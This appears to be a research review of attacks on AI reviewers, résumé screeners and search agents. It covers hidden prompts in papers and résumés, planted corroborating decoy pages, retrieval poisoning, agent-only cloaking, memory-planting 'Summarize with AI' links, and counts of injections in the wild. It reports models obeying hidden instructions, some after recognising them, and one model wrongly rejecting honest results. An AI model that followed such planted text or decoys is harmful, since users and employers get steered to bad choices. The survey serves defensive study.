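Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper in three versions: unchanged, with a short request for high scores added, and with a short request for low scores added. The table shows the share of papers that each of a selection of these models rated borderline accept or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

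| Model | Unchanged | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Several models already scored papers so highly that a request for high scores could hardly raise the results. The request for low scores better measures how much the added text controlled these models. With that request, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium went from accepting nearly every paper to accepting none, while Ministral 8B still accepted 42%. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 barely reacted, but they also gave ratings that did not exist on the review form in 56% and 70% of cases, respectively. Their apparent resistance may reflect a general failure to follow instructions. Keuper placed the text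 directly in the model's input, so the results apply to hidden text only if it survives extraction.

*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden prompt of a kind found in real papers. Here too, the model rated the papers highly even without the prompt, giving the two test papers averages of 8.3 and 8. With the prompt, it still listed weaknesses, although the prompt told it not to.

In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that hidden instructions raised scores modestly but left the topics of the reviews almost unchanged, so an editor who read only the comments might see no sign of manipulation.

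Hidden instructions still worked in the most recent of these experiments. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They used a custom font that showed human readers harmless words while software extracted an instruction to write a positive review. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised a substantial fraction to acceptance-level ratings, though its effect varied sharply between model families. The models also differed in how generously they scored papers without any instruction. Llama 3.3 70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 rated papers from ICLR 2023 and 2025 about half a point lower.

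### Claims that the tricks always work, or no longer do

Job seekers have shared hidden prompts online as a reliable way to get interviews. Rumage (2025), in *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications without a hidden prompt, then six from 30 with one. The graduate may also have applied for different jobs or at a better time of year, which could explain some or all of the difference.

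The experiments with success rates near 100% are better evidence, but they cover a narrow set of systems, including GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 Mini as a paper reviewer, and Barach's simulated screener. In all of these experiments, the decoy reached the screener and no person checked the result. The much lower rates for GPT-5 Mini with high reasoning show that the tricks do not always work.

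The recruiters in Rumage's article say that hidden prompts do not work at all, mainly because of hiring software and procedures. Applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications, strip out formatting, which makes white text visible to recruiters. Few employers paste a résumé into ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good, and a person usually makes the decision. These are good reasons to doubt that a hidden prompt will get someone hired, but they don't show that a model would ignore it. Recruiters also don't know how many hidden prompts they have missed.

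Even if instructions planted for the agents stopped working, false evidence might still mislead them. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in real résumés, and over 90% of it contained no explicit instruction.

### Screeners that prefer their own model's writing

An applicant may also gain an advantage without adding anything false or hidden. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé and left the rest unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's.

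After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other measurable features, the larger models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%. Three models that the researchers compared with human judges chose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the person's. In simulated hiring rounds, applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries.

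Much of this may be a preference for AI writing in general. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, their preference for their own was weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text reduced its bias from 82 to 61 points. Having it vote alongside two small models reduced the bias to 30. But replacing the small models with random voters would have reduced it to about 41, so the vote may have diluted GPT-4o's good judgment along with its bias.

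*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of the models scored them, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. When the screener also saw the CV, the strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. For comparison, the better-matched half of the candidates scored 2.25 points higher than the rest on their CVs alone.

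Small differences can still matter near the cutoff. In the worst case, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. As a result, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places on the shortlist, in addition to about two who would have lost them anyway through random variation in the scores. None of the candidates had applied for these jobs, so their letters may differ from those of people who chose where to apply.

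Pagan and colleagues traced the preferences mostly to style. The screeners favored letters that closely matched the job advertisement and were easy to read, and showed little sign of responding to anything else about the writer model. An applicant could therefore benefit from choosing a writing tool whose style the screener favors, even if every statement in the letter is true.

Unlike the decoys in the other experiments, the letter contains no false claim or hidden instruction for a filter to remove, and many applicants will benefit by accident. It is closer to the product descriptions that Allouah and colleagues' seller agent rewrote to appeal to a buyer. The employer can still lose a better candidate, and applicants who can't afford the tools that screeners favour are the most likely to miss out.

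## Experiments on agents that search the web and retrieve documents

A search agent chooses what to read from a vast number of pages, whereas a screening agent reads whatever the applicant submits. A planted page can therefore mislead a search agent only if the agent retrieves it. Many experiments skip retrieval and give the planted page directly to the model, which partly explains why their success rates look so high.

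### From query to citation

If a user asks for a quiet kettle under $50, the agent turns the request into one or more search queries. A search engine finds pages in its index that match each query and ranks them. The agent, or a second ranking program, then selects a handful, because an answer can draw on only a few pages. The model writes its answer from the selected text and adds citations. Some agents read only the snippet under each search result, while others open the whole page. Deep-research agents repeat the cycle many times and write a long report.

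A planted page therefore has to meet two conditions. The agent must retrieve it, and the model must then believe it. If $E$ means that the agent retrieves the page and $M$ means that it recommends the planted product, then:

$$P(M) = P(E) \times P(M \mid E)$$

If an agent retrieves the page in 20% of runs and recommends the product in half of those, the overall rate is 10%. An experimenter who hands the page to the model would report 50%. (The formula assumes that the agent never recommends the product without seeing the page, which is a safe assumption for an invented product.)

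### Early results and the sellers' dilemma

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested systems that answer from a database of documents. An attacker who planted five texts per question in a database of millions got the system to give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. But the attacker could write to the database directly. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the method works only if the system retrieves more planted texts than correct ones.

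The first study of generative engine optimisation, *GEO* (2023), was meant to help honest publishers. Its methods, such as adding citations and statistics to a page, raised the page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) studied sellers who manipulate the model. The researchers asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products and varied how many of the product pages tried to steer the choice. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each had a reason to manipulate the model, but when they all did, they pushed every listing down. Baxi and colleagues later found a similar effect with résumés, where an added sentence helped less as more applicants used it.

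Sellers who compete repeatedly might refrain from attacks for fear of retaliation. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models this as a repeated game and finds that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. One plausible reason is that a cap also weakens the retaliation that deters cheating. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) criticises earlier work on honest optimisation for letting only one publisher optimise at a time, so the reported gains may shrink once rivals do the same.

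### One planted page or several

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected ten real search results for each of 225 product queries, mainly in Chinese. They then replaced the leading brand in some of the pages with an invented one. When they altered the top three pages, 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases. The models never recommended it in 275 checks with the original pages.

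A single altered page rarely fooled a model unless it ranked first in the search results. In first place, it fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time. In second to tenth place, the average rate across six models was 1% to 4%. The top result is also unusually likely to be a site where outsiders can post. In over half of the queries, it was a forum, blog or similar site open to anyone with an account.

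The models were much easier to fool about restaurants (82%) than about phones and computers (23%). They were fooled least in categories where, without searching, they mostly recommended the same real brands. A model that has already learned the main phone makers can compare a page with that knowledge, but it lacks similar knowledge of restaurants in Shenzhen.

Swapping the brand name is a test that favors the attacker, because it gives the invented brand a genuine page's praise and removes a real competitor. The effect was weaker on average when Luo and Chen instead added a paragraph about the invented brand and left the rest of the page unchanged.

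*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agents could search again if results seemed doubtful. The researchers placed different decoys among real search results and counted how often the agents recommended the attacker's product or service.

| Decoy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
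| Hidden instruction | 0.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% |
| False claim in the search snippet only | 1.2% |
| One source posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three sources that agree | 24.8% |
| Three sources that agree and cite one another | 37.2% |

This comparison is some of the best support for the claim that false evidence now works better than prompt injection, because it placed both in the same hidden parts of the same pages. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the injected instruction succeeded 2.3% of the time and the false evidence 18.2%.

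Adding planted sources raised the success rate only if they looked different from one another. On Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating one source made almost no difference. Rank had no significant effect either. This seems to contradict Luo and Chen, but they tested a single page, while this comparison used three planted sources. An agent may overlook one page far down the list more easily than three that support each other.

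The two experiments disagree more seriously about which models are safe.

| Model | Invented brand swapped into three real pages | Planted sources, average of all decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in the first experiment and the least resistant in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted sources as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. Pages that were genuine except for a brand name would be harder for it to flag, and in the first experiment it could not search for more. The experiments also used different languages and topics, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Neither ranking alone is a reliable basis for choosing a model that resists decoys.

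Claude's caution also caused errors in a smaller test about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases with honest search results. GPT-5.4-mini handled all ten honest cases well, but recommended an invented add-on in all ten cases where three planted sources supported it.

A single planted site can do more damage than these averages suggest. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test called SafeSearch, in which adding one unreliable website to real search results succeeded 90.5% of the time against the most vulnerable system. False claims that were hard to check did the most harm.

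### Agents that run many searches

An agent that keeps searching could find evidence against a false claim or more planted pages that repeat it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, compared agents that searched repeatedly with agents that had to answer from one set of full pages. Repeated searching reduced recommendations of invented brands for both models in this comparison, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, but it did not reliably make the agents better at recognising what was wrong with the evidence.

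The main experiment tested ten models, with 770 planted pages among 72,039 real ones. The researchers presented the same false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, inside a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent support from ratings, certificates and reports. They counted only runs in which the agent encountered the invented brand.

| Model | Bare assertion | Guide or review | Apparent support |
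|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |

The agents looked for and read independent evidence about the invented brand in only about 2% of these runs, or 17% if the prompt warned them about planted content. With the warning, they checked equally often for all three presentations, but still endorsed the brand in 29% of runs with a bare assertion and 39% with apparent support, so less checking doesn't seem to explain the higher rate. Agents accepted the claim first and found independent evidence later in only 23 of the warned runs, too few to estimate how often such evidence changes an agent's judgment.

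Reasoning helped here, cutting the rate from 48% to 38% for Kimi-K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8-27B. But in Luo and Chen's experiment, it made two other models easier to fool, by 9 and 18 percentage points. The reason may be that Bi and colleagues' agents could search again when they had doubts, while Luo and Chen's models could only think harder about the ten pages they had. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same models.

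Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran questions on 11 topics through three open-source research systems, using real search results. Whenever a system retrieved a forum thread or similar page that the researchers had chosen, their software added about 13 words to the snippet to promote an invented product or service. This did not change the live web.

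| System | Retrieved the page | Mentioned the product after retrieving the page | Mentioned the product overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The retrieval rates are high because differently worded questions on the same topic often led to the same few discussions. The researchers chose the page that each system had retrieved most often for the topic. They also chose topics on which people tend to consult forums. The rates still varied widely, and no system retrieved the chosen page for weight-loss supplements. In a separate test of 460 more varied questions about supplements, Co-STORM retrieved altered content in 21.5% of runs. It mentioned the invented compound in 46.5% of those runs, or 10% of all runs.

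When the systems read full Reddit threads, the planted text made up at most about 4% of the retrieved words, but the systems still mentioned the product in 30–53% of the runs where that text was retrieved.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the planted text might mislead a newer one less often. The retrieval rates depend more on the search engine and the system's design than on the model. Commercial systems differ widely in how often they cite user-generated pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's.

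### SafeGEO and unsuitable products

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) promoted products that a real shopping search had found but that were not the best match for the user, rather than invented brands, which a model might reject simply because they are unfamiliar. They wrote 600 requests for six kinds of product, including office chairs and baby monitors, and used ChatGPT's shopping research to collect candidates and sources. They then used GPT-5.5 to identify each user's firm requirements and preferences, and ranked the products against these. The tested models were not given this ranking.

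For each request, the researchers picked three products that were not the best match and promoted them one at a time, using a synthetic seller's page. The page had 22 misleading versions and a truthful one that mentioned the product's relevant shortcoming. All had the same ten-line layout and similar lengths, so format alone could not explain a difference in results. The table averages the eight misleading versions designed to resemble what a seller might write.

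| Model | Promoted product in top three, truthful page | Promoted product in top three, misleading page | First choice breaks a firm requirement, truthful page | First choice breaks a firm requirement, misleading page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

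Gemma's top three suggestions included a best match in 68% of cases with a misleading page, compared with 71% with a truthful one. A shopper who compared all three could often still find it, but an agent that bought its first choice would usually buy something unsuitable.

The product still reached the top three 59% of the time when Gemma's answer identified its shortcoming, compared with 93% when the answer did not.

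Wen and colleagues gave the sources directly to the models, so these rates cover only the second condition. Three of the four models are fairly small, and none is among the strongest available. However, the differences between the truthful and misleading pages are so large that moderate errors in GPT-5.5's rankings are unlikely to explain them.

### Pages served only to agents

Many agents identify themselves when they request a page, so a website can show them content that people never see, a practice called cloaking. Websites have long done this to search engines, but people who clicked on a result would see the real page and could notice the difference, while someone who reads only an agent's answer doesn't see the page at all. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how cloaked pages could form a parallel web for agents, which are easier to identify than people because their software looks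 so alike.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested whether 4,705 popular sites treat AI agents differently from human visitors. They requested the same pages as an ordinary Chrome browser and under the names of AI agents, and repeated the Chrome visits to allow for normal changes such as rotating headlines. When they used ChatGPT's name, 21% of the sites refused the request and about 5% returned an altered page. But 2.9% of sites also returned altered pages to a bot with a made-up name, so the effect specific to AI names is less than two percentage points.

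Text written for AI and withheld from browsers was very rare. The researchers found it on four sites. On three, it was guidance for AI systems reading documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored copy. Ordinary browsers did not receive it, nor did a visitor identifying itself as Google's crawler.

Much more of the text aimed at AI is public. About 17% of the 6,648 domains that responded had an llms.txt file, a page of information for language models. On about 70 sites, the file included directions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources or which of its products to recommend. Leaving these directions in the file, rather than removing them, made every tested model more likely to act as directed.

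Altered pages can change what users learn. When a site replaced the content, the share of pages on which agents gave materially different answers was 31 to 60 percentage points higher than it was between two ordinary browser visits.

The count of four sites is probably too low. The researchers used the agents' names but not their companies' network addresses, and many sites evidently check the address. Anthropic's real page-fetching service retrieved 77% of the tested pages that had refused a visitor using only its name. A site could therefore show a deceptive page only to genuine agents, and this comparison would miss it.

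### Where honest optimisation ends

Clear writing, relevant statistics and good citations make a page more useful and help it get into AI answers. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, argue that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than method. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) similarly distinguishes rewriting for legitimate visibility from input designed to manipulate the engine. As with spoofing, this distinction is hard to apply because intent isn't visible on the page.

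Wen and colleagues judge a rewrite by its result. They count it as harmful if it moves a product up the ranking even though the product breaks a firm requirement or is a worse match than the best one. This works in an experiment because the researchers have a reference ranking, which a search engine usually lacks. An honest page can also promote the wrong product by accident.

Their list of techniques is easier to apply to an individual page:

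- claiming that the product meets a need it does not meet
- leaving out a limitation that matters to the buyer
- burying the buyer's question under irrelevant praise
- presenting a seller's material as independent
- adding impressive evidence that does not support the claim
- using layout or repetition to make the product stand out to a model
- giving instructions to the model

False claims, hidden limitations and disguised authorship are deceptive by most standards. Prominent layout is harder to condemn, because a clear list of questions and answers also helps people. One of the misleading pages used only irrelevant praise and prominent presentation, yet it raised how often the promoted product appeared in Gemma's top three from 3.4% to 79.3%. Pages with false claims had about the same effect, so a rule against false statements alone would still allow misleading pages that work about as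 well.

However, honest optimisers may not be at a disadvantage. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports a method that raised visibility more than adversarial strategies did, without making the engine's answers less useful. In *E-GEO* (2025), a short instruction to flag questionable content put overt manipulation at a disadvantage, and automated optimisers tended towards ordinary, non-manipulative prose.

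### What search engines might filter out

Search engines try to remove spam before an agent sees it, but most of these experiments begin after that filtering. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that research on optimisation usually keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed. Luo and Chen assume that the planted pages already rank among the top results, and Chen, Ren and colleagues assume that at least one planted page does so for every targeted query.

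This matters most for decoys that need several pages. If three planted pages each had an independent 20% chance of reaching the results, all three would appear in fewer than 1% of searches. Pages promoted together may well appear together, so the real figure could be much higher.

Spam filters probably stop some decoys far better than others. Li and colleagues cite measurements of working AI search engines in which the retrieval stage removed traditional search spam, but manipulation aimed at the language model still succeeded. There is little for a spam filter to detect in a fluent, relevant page with a few misleading sentences.

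Even Zhang and colleagues, who used real search results, added the planted text only after the search engine had returned the page. A real comment would have to get past moderators and stay up until the search engine indexed it, and they tested neither step. They considered it unethical to do so, because it would have meant publishing false recommendations where real people could find them.

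## What has been counted and observed in deployed systems

Publishing a false recommendation to see which agents repeat it could mislead real people. Researchers can instead look for decoys that others have already planted, or ask deployed chatbots ordinary questions and check the answers. Counting planted decoys shows how often people try to mislead a system, but not whether they succeed. When researchers check answers, they can measure how often a chatbot sends people to a bad source, but they usually can't tell whether anyone designed that source to fool it.

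Many of the figures come from companies that sell security, hiring or marketing services. These companies often have data nobody else can get, but they also gain customers if the problem looks serious.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The most careful count comes from hiring, where Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a company that makes recruiting software. Of these, 83,277 went through its applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems and date from July 2019 to December 2025.

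The researchers built two detectors for text that is in the PDF file but not on the page a recruiter sees. The cascade detector first uses simple rules to find tiny type, text close to the colour of its background, and text that leaves almost no mark when software draws the page. It sends only the suspicious excerpts to a language model, which classifies each as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. The comparison detector gives a model the page images and all the text extracted from the file, and prompts it to identify what appears only in the extracted text.

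Both detectors successfully processed 62,029 résumés from the matching product. Zhang and colleagues then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100% |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60% |
| Comparison detector only | 85 | 85 | 48% |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0% |

The cascade detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, follows from the first two rows:

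$$\frac{517 \times 1.00 + 276 \times 0.60}{517 + 276} = 86\%$$

The comparison detector did better, at 93%, but running it on the whole collection would have cost about $2,680. The cascade detector cost about $20, so the researchers used it for the full count. The cascade flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the matching product and 0.91% in the tracking systems.

Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but about one in seven of the flags is probably wrong, which alone would reduce the share to 0.9%. The detectors may also have missed some hidden text. If 2% of the unflagged résumés contained it, a sample of 100 of them would still include none about 13% of the time. The true share is probably close to 1%, but the hand check can't rule out a share two or three times as high.

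### A sevenfold rise and a falling share

*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study, reported that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. In the matching product, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0% over the same period.

The two figures are compatible if the sevenfold rise refers to the number of altered résumés. Zhang and colleagues estimated that number by multiplying each month's share by the total number of résumés hireEZ handled. The total must have grown about tenfold for the number to rise sevenfold while the share fell by a third. Recruiters using the product had many more altered résumés to catch, but the average applicant had not become more likely to submit one.

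In the older data from the tracking systems, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the increase and that fear of detection caused the decline. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

Applicants were hiding text in résumés well before employers used language models to screen them, though the models may have given applicants a new reason to do it. The early hidden text was mostly skills or job-related terms, which could influence software that searched for keywords.

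Explicit instructions were rare even in the later data, appearing in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching product and 4.3% in the tracking systems. That is roughly 140 résumés in all, or one in 1,400. The other flagged résumés contained hidden information, most often a list of skills, but sometimes work experience, credentials or requirements copied from the job posting. Kingery greatly overstates the frequency of hidden instructions by attributing them to the whole 1%.

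The study measures hidden text more reliably than deception, since the hidden information may be true. An applicant who knows Python may hide the word twenty times to pass a keyword filter, and the researchers did not check whether applicants had the skills they listed in hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, also told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text.

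Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text worked, because their data did not include hiring decisions and they did not want to harm applicants or interfere with a working system. Neil Gong, one of the researchers, told Kingery that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study provides no evidence for that. People make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ.

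### Estimates from 1% to 41%

Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, has put the share of résumés with hidden tricks at about 1%, while the staffing company ManpowerGroup has reported about 10%. In a Greenhouse survey, 41% of job seekers admitted using hidden instructions or text.

Detection errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 1% and 10%. If Zhang and colleagues' detectors had missed hidden text in 9% of the unflagged résumés, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 of those résumés would be less than one in a thousand. More likely, the companies have different applicants or count different things. A detector that flags all invisible text will report more cases than one that excludes design elements and conversion errors. In hireEZ's data, the cascade detector's simple rules flagged about 2% of résumés, and the language model then cleared about half of those.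 A similar breakdown would make ManpowerGroup's figure easier to interpret.

The 41% refers to people, while the other figures refer to documents. Someone who hides text in one of 40 applications counts fully toward the 41% but submits only one altered résumé. If everyone in that group did this, about 1% of all résumés would contain hidden text. Some respondents may also have counted keywords they added in plain view. The survey is useful evidence that many people are willing to try the trick, but weak evidence of how often recruiters will encounter it.

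### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints, papers that researchers post online before formal review. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The journal *Nature* found 18 such papers in its own search. Most were in computer science, and typical prompts were instructions for an AI reviewer to write a positive review or leave out criticism.

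Some authors defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who broke a ban on using AI. That defense would be reasonable for a hidden request to include an unusual word, since the word would expose the reviewer without changing the paper's score. A request for praise is harder to defend, because the author benefits if it works and the editor may never notice.

These discoveries prove that authors have tried the method, but not how often. A search for known phrases in public preprints will miss other wording and manuscripts that authors submitted privately to a journal. The discoveries also don't show that any of the 18 papers received a better review. Keuper's experiment shows that such a prompt can completely change some models' ratings, but it could affect a real review only if the reviewer gave the file to a susceptible model through software that preserved the hidden text.

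### Instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers then sorted the matches. They grouped similar matches to make this manageable. About half of the matches across the whole study were real prompt injections.

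Common Crawl contained 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of the archive's 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly equivalent to websites. Another scan, of 217 million web server responses, found injection attempts on 30 sites. The two scans found fairly similar rates, with one affected site for every 4 million pages in Common Crawl and one for every 7 million responses in the other scan.

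To study a wider variety of injections, Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They searched these specifically for injections, so the added cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The combined collection has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The table shows their apparent purposes, and some injections have more than one.

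| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve someone's reputation or visibility | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Only about a tenth of the injections are meant to promote something, including 1,040 that promote content or products, 502 meant to get positive reviews and 48 that promote job candidates. Most of the others seem to come from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages for AI. A site owner who tells a data-collecting program to output random numbers wants to make copying the site less useful. Counting all 15,387 injections as attacks on shoppers or employers would exaggerate that danger about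 tenfold.

The number of pages also overstates the number of people involved. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections, and one site can repeat the same text on every page. The 542 injections written to make AI systems cite a particular source came from two hosts.

About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as code comments or HTTP headers (technical notes that a server sends with a page). Many agents probably never pass the headers to their language model, in which case an instruction there can't influence the answer.

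Khodayari and colleagues also looked for older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Of the pages archived a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. They conclude that injections are highly durable, but their sample includes only pages that still had one in October 2025, so it misses pages whose owners had removed it by then. In January 2026 they revisited the pages with injections in the main body of the code, and the text was missing from about a third. Some of those sites may have been hiding it from automated visitors, but the result suggests that injections disappear faster than the archive comparison implies.

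Unlike the résumé researchers, they tested whether the instructions worked. They took 100 different injections from real pages and gave each page to 13 models to summarise, in four input formats, for 5,200 runs in total. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received only the page's plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its code. The smaller models followed it in 8% of plain-text runs. The commercial models whose size is not public did so in five of 800 runs across all formats. In six runs, a model correctly identified the injection and followed it anyway.

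These rates are far below the 42% to 69% in StakeBench, where the researchers had selected attacks that worked. A typical injection on the web is crude, and its author may never have tested it. But the 100 web injections were a random sample, not limited to promotional ones, and the task was only to summarise a page, so the result doesn't show how often promotional injections would change what an agent buys.

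The scan would also miss unfamiliar phrases, text in most languages other than English, and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. More importantly, it could not count false evidence, such as fake reviews. The résumé study's method could count hidden information but not lies in visible text.

Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, and cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks described from its own monitoring. Neither company estimated what share of the web contains injections. A 32% increase from one page in 124,000 would still leave them very rare on a randomly chosen page, but an agent that reads many job listings or shopping sites may meet them more often. Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates in both categories, even among some popular sites.

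### Promotional instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stores this instruction may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

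This differs from an ordinary injection because the user technically submits the text, so even a model that perfectly separated users' instructions from web pages could obey it. Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead and to review their assistant's saved memories.

Over 60 days, its researchers found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in emailed links. The companies were all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Free software for adding these buttons probably helped the practice spread. Its promoters described the software as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

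Microsoft sells security software and its own AI assistant, so it had good access to the data and an interest in publicising the threat. It called the practice widespread, but 31 companies is a small number, and it is unclear how many the researchers could have observed. The report also gives no figure for how many people clicked a button or received a biased recommendation. Its researchers said the prompts' effects varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, they could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Microsoft's Copilot.

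### Fake shops in chatbot answers

Audits start with the answers that users receive. In November 2026, the brand-protection company Podqi published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The company asked them about 151 brands, including where to buy them and whether they had regional websites. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, gives the total as 6,795 answers. Podqi then checked the answers for links to risky shops, including ones that impersonated a real retailer, revived the name of a defunct one or sold imitations.

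Landymore reports that Perplexity showed a risky shop in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Across all three, 57% of the answers that showed a risky shop recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the user. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT warned users most often, but in only 24% of the answers where it showed one.

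Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a higher figure from Podqi, with over 18% of answers pointing to "fraudulent or invalid" websites. The lower figures describe a clearer danger, because "invalid" may cover dead links and other errors that cannot cost a shopper money. Counting those errors would explain at least part of the difference.

Those figures don't represent the risk of an average shopping question, because Podqi's questions were mostly about finding a brand's shop, and smaller brands and questions about regional websites produced more risky answers. A person who asks for the best kettle under $50 might face a lower risk or a different one.

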